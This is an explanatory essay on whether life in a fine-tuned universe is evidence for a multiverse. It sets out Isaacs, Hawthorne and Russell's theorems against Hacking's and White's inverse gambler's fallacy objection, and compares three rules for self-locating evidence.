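# Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell on whether our own existence is evidence for a multiverse

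## The fine-tuning argument for many universes and the inverse gambler's fallacy

The fine-tuning argument for a multiverse starts from the finding that life needs very special physical conditions, and treats the existence of life as evidence that ours is one universe among many. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) argue that life in our own universe is evidence for a multiverse, at least under some simplifying assumptions, because the leading theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world all give this result. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White think instead that the argument repeats a mistake that a gambler might make about a pair of dice.

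### What fine-tuning would show

The universe is fine-tuned for life if life requires physical constants and initial conditions in a very narrow range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry collects the usual examples. If the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. If it had been weaker by a similar amount, stars would have made few or no elements heavier than hydrogen. The energy density of empty space is a more extreme case. Galaxies could not form if it were more than a few orders of magnitude larger than it is, yet theory leads physicists to expect a value between 10^50 and 10^123 times larger. Some physicists disagree that the habitable range is so narrow. Fred Adams thinks it is quite considerable, and that other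 settings might have suited life better than ours do.

The argument also needs a step from "narrow range" to "improbable". The philosopher D. H. Mellor rejects this step in a chapter of the 2003 collection *God and Design*. He argues that nothing comes before the initial conditions of a single universe, so nothing could have given them a physical chance, high or low. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that the step is controversial, but they follow the physicists, who are comfortable making claims about improbability. They write p for the probability that a single universe contains life, so fine-tuning becomes the claim that p is very small.

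The multiverse hypothesis here is that there are n universes rather than one, where n is large. Each has its own constants and initial conditions, which are determined at random and independently of the others.

In this debate, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. By a theorem of the probability calculus, this happens exactly when the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Confirmation can be slight, and it can leave an implausible hypothesis implausible, so neither side needs to settle how likely a multiverse was before the evidence was counted. Since nobody has ever been unsure whether there is life, Isaacs and colleagues measure confirmation from an ur-prior. This is a probability, assigned before counting any evidence, that encodes how strongly evidence supports hypotheses. It need not match anyone's past belief.

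Suppose now that all we knew was that some universe or other contains life. On the single-universe hypothesis the probability of this is p. With n universes, each one lacks life with probability 1 − p, and all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one has life is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The evidence multiplies the odds of the multiverse hypothesis by the ratio of the two:

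(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

Suppose each universe independently has a probability p = 1/10 of containing life. The evidence that some universe has life then has probability 0.1 given one universe and about 0.34 given four, so it favors four universes by a factor of about 3.4. Someone who started with a probability of 1/3 for four universes (odds of 1 to 2) ends with odds of 3.4 to 2, or a probability of about 63%. As the number of universes grows, the factor approaches 1/p, so it can get close to a billion if life has a one-in-a-billion chance in each universe. If life is certain in any universe, the factor is 1 and the evidence favors neither hypothesis. White accepts this reasoning if our evidence is that some universe has life. The dispute is over whether that is the right description of what we know.

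### Hacking's dice and White's alpha

In a story Hacking published in 1987, an onlooker asks a gambler whether the coming roll of the dice is the first of the night or one of many. The gambler sees the roll come up double six and decides that there have probably been quite a few rolls. This is a mistake, because a double six has a 1 in 36 chance on any throw, so seeing one is not evidence of how many throws came before. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. In the familiar gambler's fallacy, someone thinks a double six is due because there hasn't been one for a long time. Hacking thought that some cosmologists make the inverse mistake when they infer a long series of other universes from one improbable universe.

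Hacking's target was universes that follow one another in time. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, extended the charge to universes that exist side by side, and turned the analogy into an argument:

1. Our evidence confirms the multiverse hypothesis only if that evidence is more likely given many universes than given one.
2. We must judge the hypothesis by all the relevant evidence we have. We know that this universe contains life, which is more than knowing that some universe does.
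3. Let "alpha" name our universe. The name sticks to that particular universe however it might have turned out, so alpha might have been lifeless, and then it would have been nobody's universe.
4. Alpha's constants and initial conditions came up at random from n′ equally likely configurations, only one of which permits life. The probability that alpha permits life is therefore 1/n′, however many other universes there are.

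It follows that life in alpha does not confirm a multiverse. (The number n′ counts ways a universe could be, and has nothing to do with n, the number of universes. In White's model 1/n′ is what p was above.)

White defends the requirement of total evidence with an example. In it, I feel sick today, and someone suggests that Adam may have got drunk last night. If I had heard only that someone was sick, that might be some evidence that Adam got drunk. But I know that I am the one who is sick, and that has no bearing on whether Adam got drunk. It doesn't help that "I am sick" entails "someone is sick". Isaacs and colleagues think White is entirely right about this.

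On the earlier numbers, learning that alpha has life would cancel the support that the four-universe hypothesis gets from the fact that some universe has life. If there are four universes and at least one has life, the probability that alpha has life is 0.1/0.34, or about 0.29. If alpha is the only universe and there is life, alpha certainly has it. So once we know that some universe has life, learning that alpha does multiplies the odds in favor of four universes by 0.29. The fact that some universe has life had multiplied those odds by 3.4, and 3.4 times 0.29 is 1, up to rounding, so the odds return to where they started, provided that White is right about the probability of life in alpha.

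White also proposes a wager to anyone still inclined to make the inference. You stand blindfolded in a large field. A draw from an urn has decided whether you are alone or in a crowd, with, say, a 30% chance of a crowd. Someone far away fires a paintball at random and it happens to hit you. If you now think a crowd is more than 30% likely, you should accept bets on a crowd at correspondingly worse odds. White would take the other side of those bets, because over many rounds a crowd will be present in only 30% of the cases in which you are hit.

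### The reply from selection effects

In the wager you are standing in the field whether or not the paintball hits you, whereas nobody exists in a universe that failed to produce life. Hacking's first critics pointed to this difference. In 1988 P. J. McGrath changed the dice story so that you take a nap and ask someone to wake you only when a double six comes up. This time, when you wake and see a double six, you have excellent evidence of many rolls, because after a single roll you would very probably still be asleep. John Leslie told an equivalent story in which a double six brings a person into existence. The same reasoning applies if a casino's doorman lets a gambler in only after a double six.

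Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, uses an urn example to explain why these cases differ. A coin toss decides whether the urn holds one ball or two, and a further toss for each ball decides whether it is big or small. A small ball comes out. If it came through a hole that lets only small balls pass, two balls become more likely, since the chance that the urn contains a small ball is 3/4 with two balls and 1/2 with one. If it came at random through a hole wide enough for any ball, the chance of seeing a small one is 1/2 either way, so seeing it is no evidence about the number of balls. The inference therefore depends on how the ball was selected. On this diagnosis, Hacking was right that the gambler reasons badly but misidentified the mistake. He blamed the specificity of the evidence, "this throw", but McGrath's sleeper has equally specific evidence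 and reasons correctly. Bradley holds that we are in the sleeper's position, since we could only have observed a universe with the right constants. Juhl (2005), in *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'*, similarly grants that the fallacy is real but denies that arguments for many universes commit it.

White replies that although we could observe only a universe that permits life, the inference also needs what White calls a converse selection effect, meaning that if some other universe had permitted life, we would have been more likely to exist and observe anything. The sleeper's case has this effect, because any double six would wake the sleeper. White thinks we are more like one of many sleepers, each with a partner who rolls once and wakes only that sleeper on a double six. Such a sleeper learns nothing on waking about how many other pairs there are. Likewise, another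 universe exactly like ours would contain people exactly like us, but as White puts it, "we do not inhabit those universes, other folks do."

Bradley finds this unconvincing, because it shows only that a universe could be just like ours without containing us, not that we could have existed only here. Whatever our existence requires (a certain kind of planet, a certain ancestry, perhaps certain matter) might have turned up in another universe, so each extra universe gives us another chance to exist. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, supports this with a calculation. Let s be the probability that we are around to observe the right constants if exactly one universe has them, and suppose, unfavourably to the multiverse hypothesis, that s is no higher if two universes have them. With one universe, the probability that we observe the right constants is sp. With two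 it is sp + sp(1 − p), which is larger. The ratio is 2 − p, which does not depend on s. So it does not matter how unlikely we were, given a universe fit for life, as long as we were equally unlikely in each of them.

White would reject that proviso. Bradley agrees that if we could have existed only in alpha, we would be back in the wide-hole case, and the constants would not confirm the multiverse. But he thinks the multiverse would then gain support from the fact that alpha exists at all. The dispute is now about where we could have existed, and it is hard to see how another analogy about dice could settle it. People have still proposed more analogies, and Isaacs and colleagues list ones involving a photographer who visits casinos, school prizes, decaying uranium atoms, off-the-rack suits and the part of Brooklyn where one's parents lived. They conclude that nobody yet understands the problem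 well enough to tell which analogies are apt.

### Universe One

Their own first reply disputes White's claim about the probability of life in alpha, not the analogies. Suppose there is either one universe, labeled "Universe One" on the outside, or two, labeled "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Each existing universe independently has a 1/n′ chance of containing life. Everybody knows these facts, but people inside a universe cannot see its label. Roger is in Universe One, though for all he can tell he might be in Universe Two. He says, "Let alpha be my universe."

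Since alpha is in fact Universe One, the objective chance that alpha would contain life is 1/n′. But White's argument needs a premise about evidence, and evidence depends on the rational prior probability of "alpha contains life", which can differ from the objective chance. Rational probability, unlike chance, depends on how one picks a thing out, which is why a person can be sure that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and doubt that Samuel Clemens did. Roger is certain that he is in alpha but uncertain whether he is in Universe One, even though these are the same universe. So he cannot assume that "alpha contains life" has the same rational probability as "Universe One contains life".

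To show that the gap can be real, Isaacs and colleagues introduce another name. Let "beta" name Universe One if Universe One contains life or is the only universe, and Universe Two otherwise. In Roger's situation beta is again Universe One, which had the same 1/n′ chance of containing life. But if there are two universes, "beta contains life" is true whenever either of them contains life. With n′ = 10, the prior probability that beta contains life is 0.1 given one universe and 0.19 given two. Learning that beta contains life would therefore nearly double the odds on two universes, even though Universe One had a one-in-ten chance of life on either hypothesis.

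Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that alpha is not beta. But Roger's description leaves it unclear what "alpha" would refer to if no universe contained life, and how probable he should think it, before any evidence, that he is in one universe rather than the other. They call it "obscure" whether the prior for "alpha contains life" is independent of the number of universes, which seems right. Being unable to see the label is not enough to undermine independence, because if alpha were as likely to be one universe as the other *regardless of which had life*, the prior would still be 1/n′. Beta has a higher prior of containing life because its definition favours a universe with life. "My universe" might do the same, since nobody can be in a lifeless one. White would reply that the universe which is in fact mine could still have been lifeless. That is true, but it concerns what could have happened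 to alpha and does not determine the rational prior. So White's 2000 argument does not prove its independence claim. The claim might still be correct, and showing that it is false requires a positive account of how such evidence works.

White had already abandoned the name in a 2003 postscript to a reprint of the article. There he considers the objection that even someone who knew only that *some* universe had life could label that universe and then say that it in particular has life. He admits that this raises difficult issues, regrets having put the argument in those terms, and restates it in the first person. If I roll a double six in my office, I have no evidence that my colleagues are rolling dice in theirs. Their rolling would make it more likely that *someone* sees a double six, but no more likely that I do. According to White's Observation Principle, which generalizes this, an observation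 I make is evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more likely that I would make that observation. This reasoning doesn't rely on names, and it would apply even if I had forgotten which member of the department I am.

Isaacs and colleagues welcome the change and accept the principle with a small technical correction. They replace "alpha contains life" with the evidence each of us can express by saying "I am in a universe that contains fine-tuned life." This is self-locating evidence, which concerns one's own place in the world, like the evidence one gets from a map when lost or from a watch after a nap. Qualitative evidence, such as "someone is in a universe that contains fine-tuned life", describes what the world contains without reference to oneself. The disagreement with White is now over whether the first-person claim is more probable given many universes than given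 one. White thinks it is not, unless one tells some dubious story in which extra universes give me extra chances to be born. Isaacs and colleagues think it is more probable under every serious rule for handling self-locating evidence. Physics may not help much in deciding between them, because cosmologists calculate the chances that various kinds of universes exist, and it is much less clear how to get from those to a probability that one of the inhabitants is me.

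## Three rules for self-locating evidence and their verdicts on a multiverse

Philosophers have no settled method for handling self-locating evidence, and Isaacs and colleagues think that every precise rule they know of faces serious objections. So they take three leading rules and work out what each implies about a multiverse. All three start from an ur-prior, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds. A world here is a complete description of what there is, in purely qualitative terms. The ur-prior gives a probability to claims such as "there are four universes" or "somebody is alive", but does not give one to "I am in a black room".

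The rules divide possible worlds into centers. A center is an agent at a time in a world, or one possible answer to "who am I, when, and in which world?" It is live if it fits all your evidence and dead otherwise. Each rule distributes the probability of the worlds among their centers, sets the dead centers to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. The rules differ only in how they distribute the probability.

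A case with three possible worlds, each with a prior probability of 1/3, shows the difference. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. All you know about your place in the world is that you are in a black room. World 1 therefore has one live center, world 2 has none, and world 3 has two.

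### Compartmentalized Conditionalization

1. Divide each world's probability evenly among its live centers.
2. Give every dead center a probability of zero.
3. Rescale so that everything adds up to one.

World 2 has no live center, so it is ruled out. Worlds 1 and 3 each keep their 1/3, with world 3's split equally between its two live centers. After rescaling, worlds 1 and 3 each have a probability of 1/2, even though world 3 has more people in black rooms. For any hypothesis about what the world contains, the rule amounts to ordinary conditioning on "someone is in a black room". The rule is motivated by the idea that purely self-locating information should not change your view of what the world contains.

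But self-locating evidence clearly should shift the odds in some cases. Isaacs and colleagues adapt an example from Weintraub's *Sleeping Beauty* (2004). Three people will exist however a fair coin lands, and the coin determines what they see. On heads, one sees a red light and two see green. On tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, the odds should be 2 to 1 in favor of tails. Yet Compartmentalized Conditionalization leaves the odds even, because somebody sees a red light either way.

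A defender can reply that nobody's evidence is just "someone sees a red light". Yours also includes particular sounds, memories and patterns of light and shade, and someone is about twice as likely to have exactly these experiences if two people see a red light as if only one does. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, answer that this works only while the population is small. In a large enough world, somebody will have those experiences whichever theory is true.

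Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, argues that ignoring the first-person part of our evidence would undermine cosmology. Take two theories on which the universe is vast and somewhat random. On the first, the background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure. On the second, it is 3.1 kelvin. Even if the second theory is correct, someone somewhere will almost certainly observe 2.7, through an illusion or a local fluctuation. "Someone observes 2.7" is therefore almost certain on both theories and supports neither, so further measurements would not help us choose between them. Bostrom treats this as a reason to take the first-person part of the evidence seriously.

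Compartmentalized Conditionalization can also make you change your mind for no apparent reason. Suppose there is an even chance of one person in a black room or two people in separate black rooms, and everyone flips a fair coin. Under this rule, you should think it 1/2 likely that you are alone before you look at your coin, and 2/5 likely after you look, whether it landed heads or tails. The rule has few defenders in physics or philosophy.

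### Self-Indication

1. Give each center the whole probability of its world.
2. Give every dead center a probability of zero.
3. Rescale so that everything adds up to one.

In the black-room case, each of the three live centers has probability 1/3 before rescaling. One is in world 1 and two are in world 3, so world 1 ends with probability 1/3 and world 3 with 2/3. In effect, the rule multiplies each world's prior by its number of live centers. It gives the right answer in the colored-lights case, because tails produces two live centers and heads produces one.

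The problem with this rule is that it supports large populations almost regardless of the evidence. The expected number of people with your evidence is a trillion times higher if there are a trillion independent universes than if there is one. Under this rule, your evidence therefore favors a trillion universes over one by a factor of a trillion, even if all you know is that you exist.

Dorr and Arntzenius object to what a bias toward high populations implies about biology. Nobody knows how easily intelligent life evolves. Yet the bias implies that, assuming the universe is finite, we should already be confident that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems, even though we have never met an alien. Dorr and Arntzenius agree that this might be true, but find it absurd to be so sure of it when we know so little. Isaacs and colleagues are more tolerant of the bias. They see some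 sense in the thought that the more people there are, the more likely you are to be one of them. They are unhappy with where this thought leads, but don't regard that as decisive.

### Self-Sampling

1. Divide each world's probability evenly among *all* its centers, live and dead.
2. Give every dead center a probability of zero.
3. Rescale so that everything adds up to one.

This rule multiplies the prior of each world by the share of its centers that are live. World 1's whole 1/3 again goes to one live center. World 3's 1/3 is divided equally among three centers, 1/9 each. The person in the white room is not a live center, so 2/9 remains for the other two. The ratio of 1/3 to 2/9 is 3 to 2, so the final probabilities are 3/5 for world 1 and 2/5 for world 3.

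Bostrom recommends reasoning as if you were a random sample from all observers. On this rule, measuring the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin is evidence that 2.7 is the true value, since a far larger share of observers would get that measurement if it were. On the minimal reading in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), the sampling metaphor means only that, before you take account of your memories, you don't know which of the memory states in the universe is yours. This reading doesn't require believing that a lottery assigned souls to bodies.

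Self-Sampling leads to the Doomsday argument, in which our early place in human history is evidence that humanity will end soon. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* gives Carter, Gott and Leslie as the best-known of several people who found it independently. In the version that Isaacs and colleagues use, Earth is the only inhabited planet, and a device has a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on it in 2200. If the device fails, humanity will last a billion years and colonize the universe. You know exactly who and when you are, so every world has one live center, but that center is a far smaller share of all the centers in a world with a long future. If a long future means a billion times as many centers, Self-Sampling raises the chance of doom from one in a million to odds of about a thousand to one in favor. The other two rules leave the chance at one in a million because they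 ignore dead centers.

For the same reason, only Self-Sampling depends on what counts as a center. Deciding whether to count ants, ant colonies or supercomputers is known as the reference class problem. Dorr and Arntzenius show that some answers have bad consequences. If only five-toed bipeds count, no amount of evidence could shake your confidence that you are one. If rocks count, the fact that you are alive strongly supports theories on which there are few rocks for each living thing. They doubt that anyone can define "observer" precisely, but they don't think this vagueness ruins the basic idea.

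### Four universes and four colors

To apply the rules to a multiverse, Isaacs and colleagues model each universe as a single room with at most one person. The prior probability is 2/3 for one universe and 1/3 for four. Each room is black, white, red or green with equal probability, independently of the others. You see that your room is black, which represents all the ordinary things you know about your surroundings.

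Suppose first that life needs no fine-tuning and every room has an occupant.

- Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, what matters is the probability that someone is in a black room. This is 1/4 with one universe and 1 − (3/4)^4, or about 0.68, with four. The evidence favors four universes by a factor of about 2.73 and raises their probability from 1/3 to about 58%.
- Under Self-Indication, what matters is the expected number of people in black rooms, which is 1/4 with one universe and 1 with four. The factor is 4, and the probability of four universes rises to 2/3.
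- Under Self-Sampling, what matters is the expected share of people who are in black rooms. It is 1/4 on both hypotheses, so the probability of four universes stays at 1/3.

We can add fine-tuning by giving each room only a 1/10 chance of having an occupant. The probability that someone is in a black room falls to 0.025 with one universe and about 0.096 with four, so the factor under Compartmentalized Conditionalization is about 3.85. The expected number of people in black rooms falls to 1/40 with one universe and 4/40 with four, so the factor under Self-Indication is still 4. Self-Sampling gives no weight to worlds without people, so it now favors the hypothesis that makes it more likely that anyone exists. That probability is 0.1 with one universe and about 0.34 with four. The expected share of people in black rooms is still 1/4 either way, so it cancels, leaving a factor of about 3.44.

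| Rule | Factor without fine-tuning (p = 1) | Factor with fine-tuning (p = 1/10) | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | about 2.73 | about 3.85 | (1 − (1 − pq)^n) / (pq) |
| Self-Indication | 4 | 4 | n |
| Self-Sampling | 1 | about 3.44 | (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p |

In the formulas, n and p mean the same as before, and q is the probability that a given occupant has your evidence (here, a black room). Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, the factor grows as a universe becomes less likely to contain *someone with your evidence*. Under Self-Sampling, it grows as a universe becomes less likely to contain *anyone*. Under Self-Indication, it depends only on the number of universes.

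The Self-Sampling formula is the same as the earlier formula for the support from "some universe has life". So under this rule, also knowing that the life is your own doesn't reduce that support, contrary to what White argued about alpha.

This holds only if you cannot tell which universe you are in. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, considers a model in which one particular universe is bound to exist on either hypothesis and we know that it is ours. Self-Sampling then makes our existence evidence *against* a multiverse. In the toy model the factor would be 3.44 divided by 4, or 0.86, because with four universes an observer might well have been in one of the others. Schell mentions that we might have discovered that ours was the first in a series of universes, but we have no such information.

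### Borges's library

Real evidence is far more detailed than the color of a room, so q is tiny, and Compartmentalized Conditionalization then gives enormous support to a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library of all possible 410-page books in a certain format, of which there are well over 10^4000. Suppose that there is either one universe or 10^100, that the prior probability of 10^100 universes is one in a million, and that no universe is more than a quadrillion light years wide or lasts more than a quadrillion years. A single universe then has room for fewer than 10^150 different books.

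Suppose you read one of these books, full of random-looking letters. Even with 10^100 universes, it is extremely improbable that someone somewhere reads exactly this text, but it is nearly 10^100 times more probable than with one. If your evidence is just that someone reads it, the odds on a multiverse go from one in a million to about 10^94 to one, without any physics. A history of the Napoleonic wars would raise the odds almost as much as gibberish, since its exact words are also very unlikely to turn up in any given universe. So would a piece of music or a sandwich, described in enough detail.

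Evidence of this kind cannot count against a multiverse, because we ordinarily learn that things of some kind exist, but not that they exist nowhere. You can see that there are brown horses. You could also see that there are no blue horses nearby, but you couldn't see that there are none anywhere in reality, which would be evidence against a large and random multiverse.

Self-Sampling blocks the inference. A multiverse makes it more likely that someone reads your book, but it also adds vastly more people reading something else, so the expected *share* of people with your evidence stays the same. If every universe is sure to have people in it, the book is no evidence for a multiverse. Self-Indication blocks only part of the inference. The details of the book make no difference, since q does not appear in the formula, but your existence alone still favors a multiverse by a factor of 10^100.

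### White's 2003 argument and the role of fine-tuning

White anticipated something like Self-Indication in the 2003 postscript. An imagined opponent there suggests that the Observation Principle can be satisfied because many beings could have been created instead of me, and more universes mean more living creatures and so more chances for me to be one of them.

White finds the metaphysics dubious, but mainly replies that the argument doesn't depend on fine-tuning, since it would work just as well if every universe were bound to produce life. White adds that fine-tuning should even weaken the argument. Extra universes add conscious beings more slowly when life is rare than when every universe has life, so they do less to raise the probability that I exist.

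Isaacs and colleagues accept that fine-tuning is irrelevant under Self-Indication, but show that it doesn't weaken the case for a multiverse. Fine-tuning reduces the expected number of people in a multiverse, as White says, but it reduces the number in a single universe by the same proportion. In the toy model, going from one universe to four raises the expected population from 1 to 4 without fine-tuning, and from 0.1 to 0.4 with it. In general, if there are n universes with an expected population of p each, the ratio is np/p, which equals n whatever the value of p.

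They also point out that Self-Indication is not the only way to satisfy the Observation Principle. Each rule can be rewritten as a prior that includes the possibility of not being an agent at all. Written this way, Self-Sampling gives "I am an observer" a prior of 0.1 with one universe and 0.34 with four. This requires assuming only that I am less likely to observe anything if nobody does, not that extra people improve my chances.

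White could grant that much and still hold that the number of universes makes no difference to whether I exist. But this would require the same cancellation as with alpha. Given that somebody exists, I would have to be only 0.29 times as likely to be an observer with four universes as with one, even though the four contain slightly more people on average. It is hard to see a reason for this unless I could have existed only in this universe.

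All three rules imply that being in a universe with fine-tuned life confirms the multiverse hypothesis, a claim that Hacking and White deny. Compartmentalized Conditionalization and Self-Sampling also imply that the fine-tuning adds to the support we would get from life alone, but Self-Indication does not.

Many people who use the fine-tuning argument also need the claim about fine-tuning. Schell objects that a reply to White proves too much if it would support a multiverse whatever physicists had found about the constants. Schell prefers Self-Sampling because it avoids this problem. But even under Self-Sampling, the support for a multiverse depends on observers being rare. If they were rare for some other reason, such as brains being hard to evolve, a multiverse would get the same support.

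Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, fine-tuning matters less with realistically detailed evidence than it does in the table. It raises the factor from 2.73 to 3.85 only because the evidence in the toy model is so coarse. If one occupant in a million had your evidence, the factor for four universes would be within 0.00001 of 4, with or without fine-tuning. With evidence as detailed as ours, fine-tuning makes a substantial difference under this rule only if there are so many universes that someone with exactly our evidence would probably exist anyway. For smaller multiverses, the case for giving fine-tuning a separate role depends on Self-Sampling, which also leads to the Doomsday argument.

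## The two theorems and the assumptions they need

Agreement among three rules would mean little if a fourth could disagree. Isaacs and colleagues consider whether an untried rule could combine a feature of Self-Indication, that fine-tuning adds nothing to the case for a multiverse, with a feature of Self-Sampling, that there is no case without fine-tuning. Under such a rule, living in a fine-tuned universe would be no evidence for a multiverse. They prove two theorems that leave very little room for a rule of this kind.

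All three rules also split a world's probability equally among its live centers, which may be a mistake. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement splits the world into branches with different physical weights, and a heavier branch plausibly deserves more probability. Some philosophers also think that evidence comes in degrees, so centers are not simply live or dead. The theorems allow for both possibilities, because they cover any method of getting from a prior over qualitative hypotheses to a posterior (the probabilities once the evidence is in), provided a few conditions hold.

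### The conditions

A prior is *separable* if it treats the contents of each universe as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, however many universes there are. Worlds here are purely qualitative, with no labels on their universes, so the formal definition has to count arrangements. Similarly, when two dice are rolled, a five and a six are twice as likely as two sixes because they can come up in two ways. The fine-tuning parameter p must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

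The next two conditions use evidential equivalence. Two centers are evidentially equivalent if their agents are alike in every respect that bears on what probabilities they should assign. Isaacs and colleagues leave open which respects those are, but they might include experiences, knowledge or personal history. *Locality* requires that if two universes are exact duplicates internally, each person in one is evidentially equivalent to a counterpart in the other. For example, if a copy of our universe had ten empty neighbors, your copy there would have the same evidence as you. Anyone who thinks evidence depends only on what goes on inside a person must accept Locality, but Locality also allows evidence to depend on a person's surroundings within the same universe.

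A posterior is *evidential* if the evidence never shifts the odds between two worlds whose inhabited universes match one to one. For example, one world might have a single inhabited universe, and another might have a copy of that universe plus an empty one. The evidence must leave the odds between these two worlds unchanged.

*Agents* is the condition that the posterior probability of there being nobody at all is zero.

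The last condition matters only for the second theorem. A posterior is *ordinary* if, supposing every universe has people in it, the evidence does not favor there being one universe over there being n.

### Multiverses smaller than 1/p

Theorem 1 is that if the prior is separable, the posterior is evidential, and Locality and Agents hold, then the evidence confirms "there are n universes" relative to "there is just one" for every possible n above 1 and below 1/p.

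The case of two universes shows how the proof works. Let p be 1/10, and let the prior probability be 1/2 that there is one universe and 1/2 that there are two. There are then five kinds of world.

| Kind of world | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| One universe, empty | 0.45 |
| One universe, inhabited | 0.05 |
| Two universes, both empty | 0.405 |
| Two universes, one inhabited | 0.09 |
| Two universes, both inhabited | 0.005 |

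There is more likely to be exactly one inhabited universe if there are two universes than if there is one. The probability is 2p(1 − p), or 0.18, with two universes and p, or 0.10, with one. Multiplying each by its prior of 1/2 gives the 0.09 and 0.05 in the table.

Separability implies that the inhabited universe has the same possible contents, with the same probabilities, in the worlds of those two rows. Locality implies that a world with one inhabited universe is evidentially equivalent to a world with a duplicate of that universe and an empty one. Since the posterior is evidential, the evidence cannot shift the odds between the two rows, which stay at 0.09 to 0.05.

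Finally, Agents eliminates the empty worlds. This leaves the single-universe hypothesis with only the 0.05 row. The two-universe hypothesis keeps the 0.09 row, plus the weight of the last row, where both universes are inhabited. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds on two universes by at least 0.09/0.05, or 1.8. The rules differ only in how much weight they give the last row. Self-Indication makes the factor exactly 2, and Self-Sampling makes it 1.9 if each inhabited universe has one person.

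With n universes, the probability that exactly one is inhabited is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by p gives a factor of at least n(1 − p)^(n−1), which is above 1 whenever n is between 1 and 1/p. Any finite multiverse therefore gains support if life is rare enough. If p is one in a billion, the evidence favors a million universes over one by a factor of at least 999,000.

The bound is much less useful when n is large compared with 1/p. With p = 1/10, it peaks at about 3.9 near ten universes and drops below 1 at 35. At a hundred universes it is about 0.003, which leaves open whether the evidence favors a hundred universes or counts heavily against them. The bound is so low there because the proof considers only worlds with exactly one inhabited universe, while a hundred universes would include ten inhabited ones on average.

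### Multiverses of any finite size

Theorem 2 removes the limit of 1/p by adding the condition that the posterior is ordinary. The evidence then confirms n universes relative to one for every possible n above 1.

The proof compares a single inhabited universe with n universes of which exactly k are inhabited, and it takes two steps. The n universes differ from a world of k universes, all inhabited, only by some empty ones, so the evidence does not shift the odds between these. Since the posterior is ordinary, the evidence does not favor one inhabited universe over k inhabited universes either. It follows that n universes with k inhabited do at least as well as one inhabited universe. This holds for every k from 1 to n, so it also holds for "n universes, at least one of them inhabited". That has a prior probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n given n universes, against p for a single inhabited universe.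 (Because the argument passes through worlds of k universes, the formal definition of separability requires some prior probability for every number of universes up to n.)

The confirmation factor is therefore at least

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

With a hundred universes and p = 1/10, this factor is just under 10, close to its limit of 1/p. The bare fact that some universe has life gives the same support. Under these conditions, then, learning that the life is our own cannot reduce that support, and White's appeal to the requirement of total evidence does not change the result.

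Isaacs and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable posterior is ordinary, and Self-Sampling can produce exceptions. Suppose that every universe has either one inhabitant or nine, with equal chance, and that you find yourself alone in yours. With one universe, the expected share of live centers is 0.5. With two, there is a 1/4 chance that both have one person, which makes every center live, and a 1/2 chance that one has one person and the other has nine, which makes a tenth of the centers live. The expected share is then 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.3, so being alone favors one universe over two by 5 to 3.

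Fine-tuning reverses this. If each universe has only a 1/10 chance of being inhabited, one universe scores 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and two universes score 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.093. The evidence favors two universes by a factor of 1.86, a little less than the 1.9 that an ordinary posterior would guarantee. For a very large number of universes, the factor would be about 2 instead of 10, because the share of live centers falls to a tenth. If each universe had a 1/2 chance of being inhabited, the factor for a very large number would be about 0.4, and the evidence would favor a single universe.

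So Theorem 2 can fail, and Isaacs and colleagues concede that our own evidence may be of this kind, since our universe looks thinly populated for an inhabited one. But their proof shows how strong such evidence must be to cancel the effect of severe fine-tuning. If p is one in a billion and n is far larger than a billion, our evidence would have to count against a multiverse by about a billion to one, on average, given that the universes had people in them.

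Hacking and White can hardly rely on this exception. For the dice, it means that if every roll of the night was a double six, seeing this double six is evidence that there was only one roll. Someone who thinks this roll is no evidence about the number of rolls should reject that too.

### Where the conditions could fail

White's position conflicts with the requirement that posteriors be evidential. Suppose, as White does, that alpha exists on either hypothesis and that I could have existed only there. Then in worlds with two universes of which one is inhabited, there is an even chance that the inhabited one is alpha. This cuts the 0.09 in the table to 0.045. Adding the 0.005 for two inhabited universes gives 0.05, the same as for the single-universe hypothesis, so the evidence favors neither. On this view, adding an empty universe to a world makes it half as likely that I am the person in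 the inhabited one, though that person's life and surroundings are the same. This is coherent if there is a fact about which universe was "mine" before anyone lived in it, but that is a large commitment, and it is hard to find anything in the dice analogy that corresponds to it.

Palonen (*Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, 2008) sides with White for much the same reason, and also argues that Bostrom's sampling assumption sometimes yields probabilities above one. That cannot happen under Self-Sampling as Isaacs and colleagues state it, because its last step rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

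Separability is the least realistic of the conditions, as Isaacs and colleagues admit. The universes in current physical theories are not entirely independent. In an extreme case, a single draw might fix the constants of every universe. Either all of them would then be habitable or none would, so extra universes would not add chances of life. Self-Sampling would give a factor of 1 if the inhabited universes were otherwise alike, though Self-Indication would still give n.

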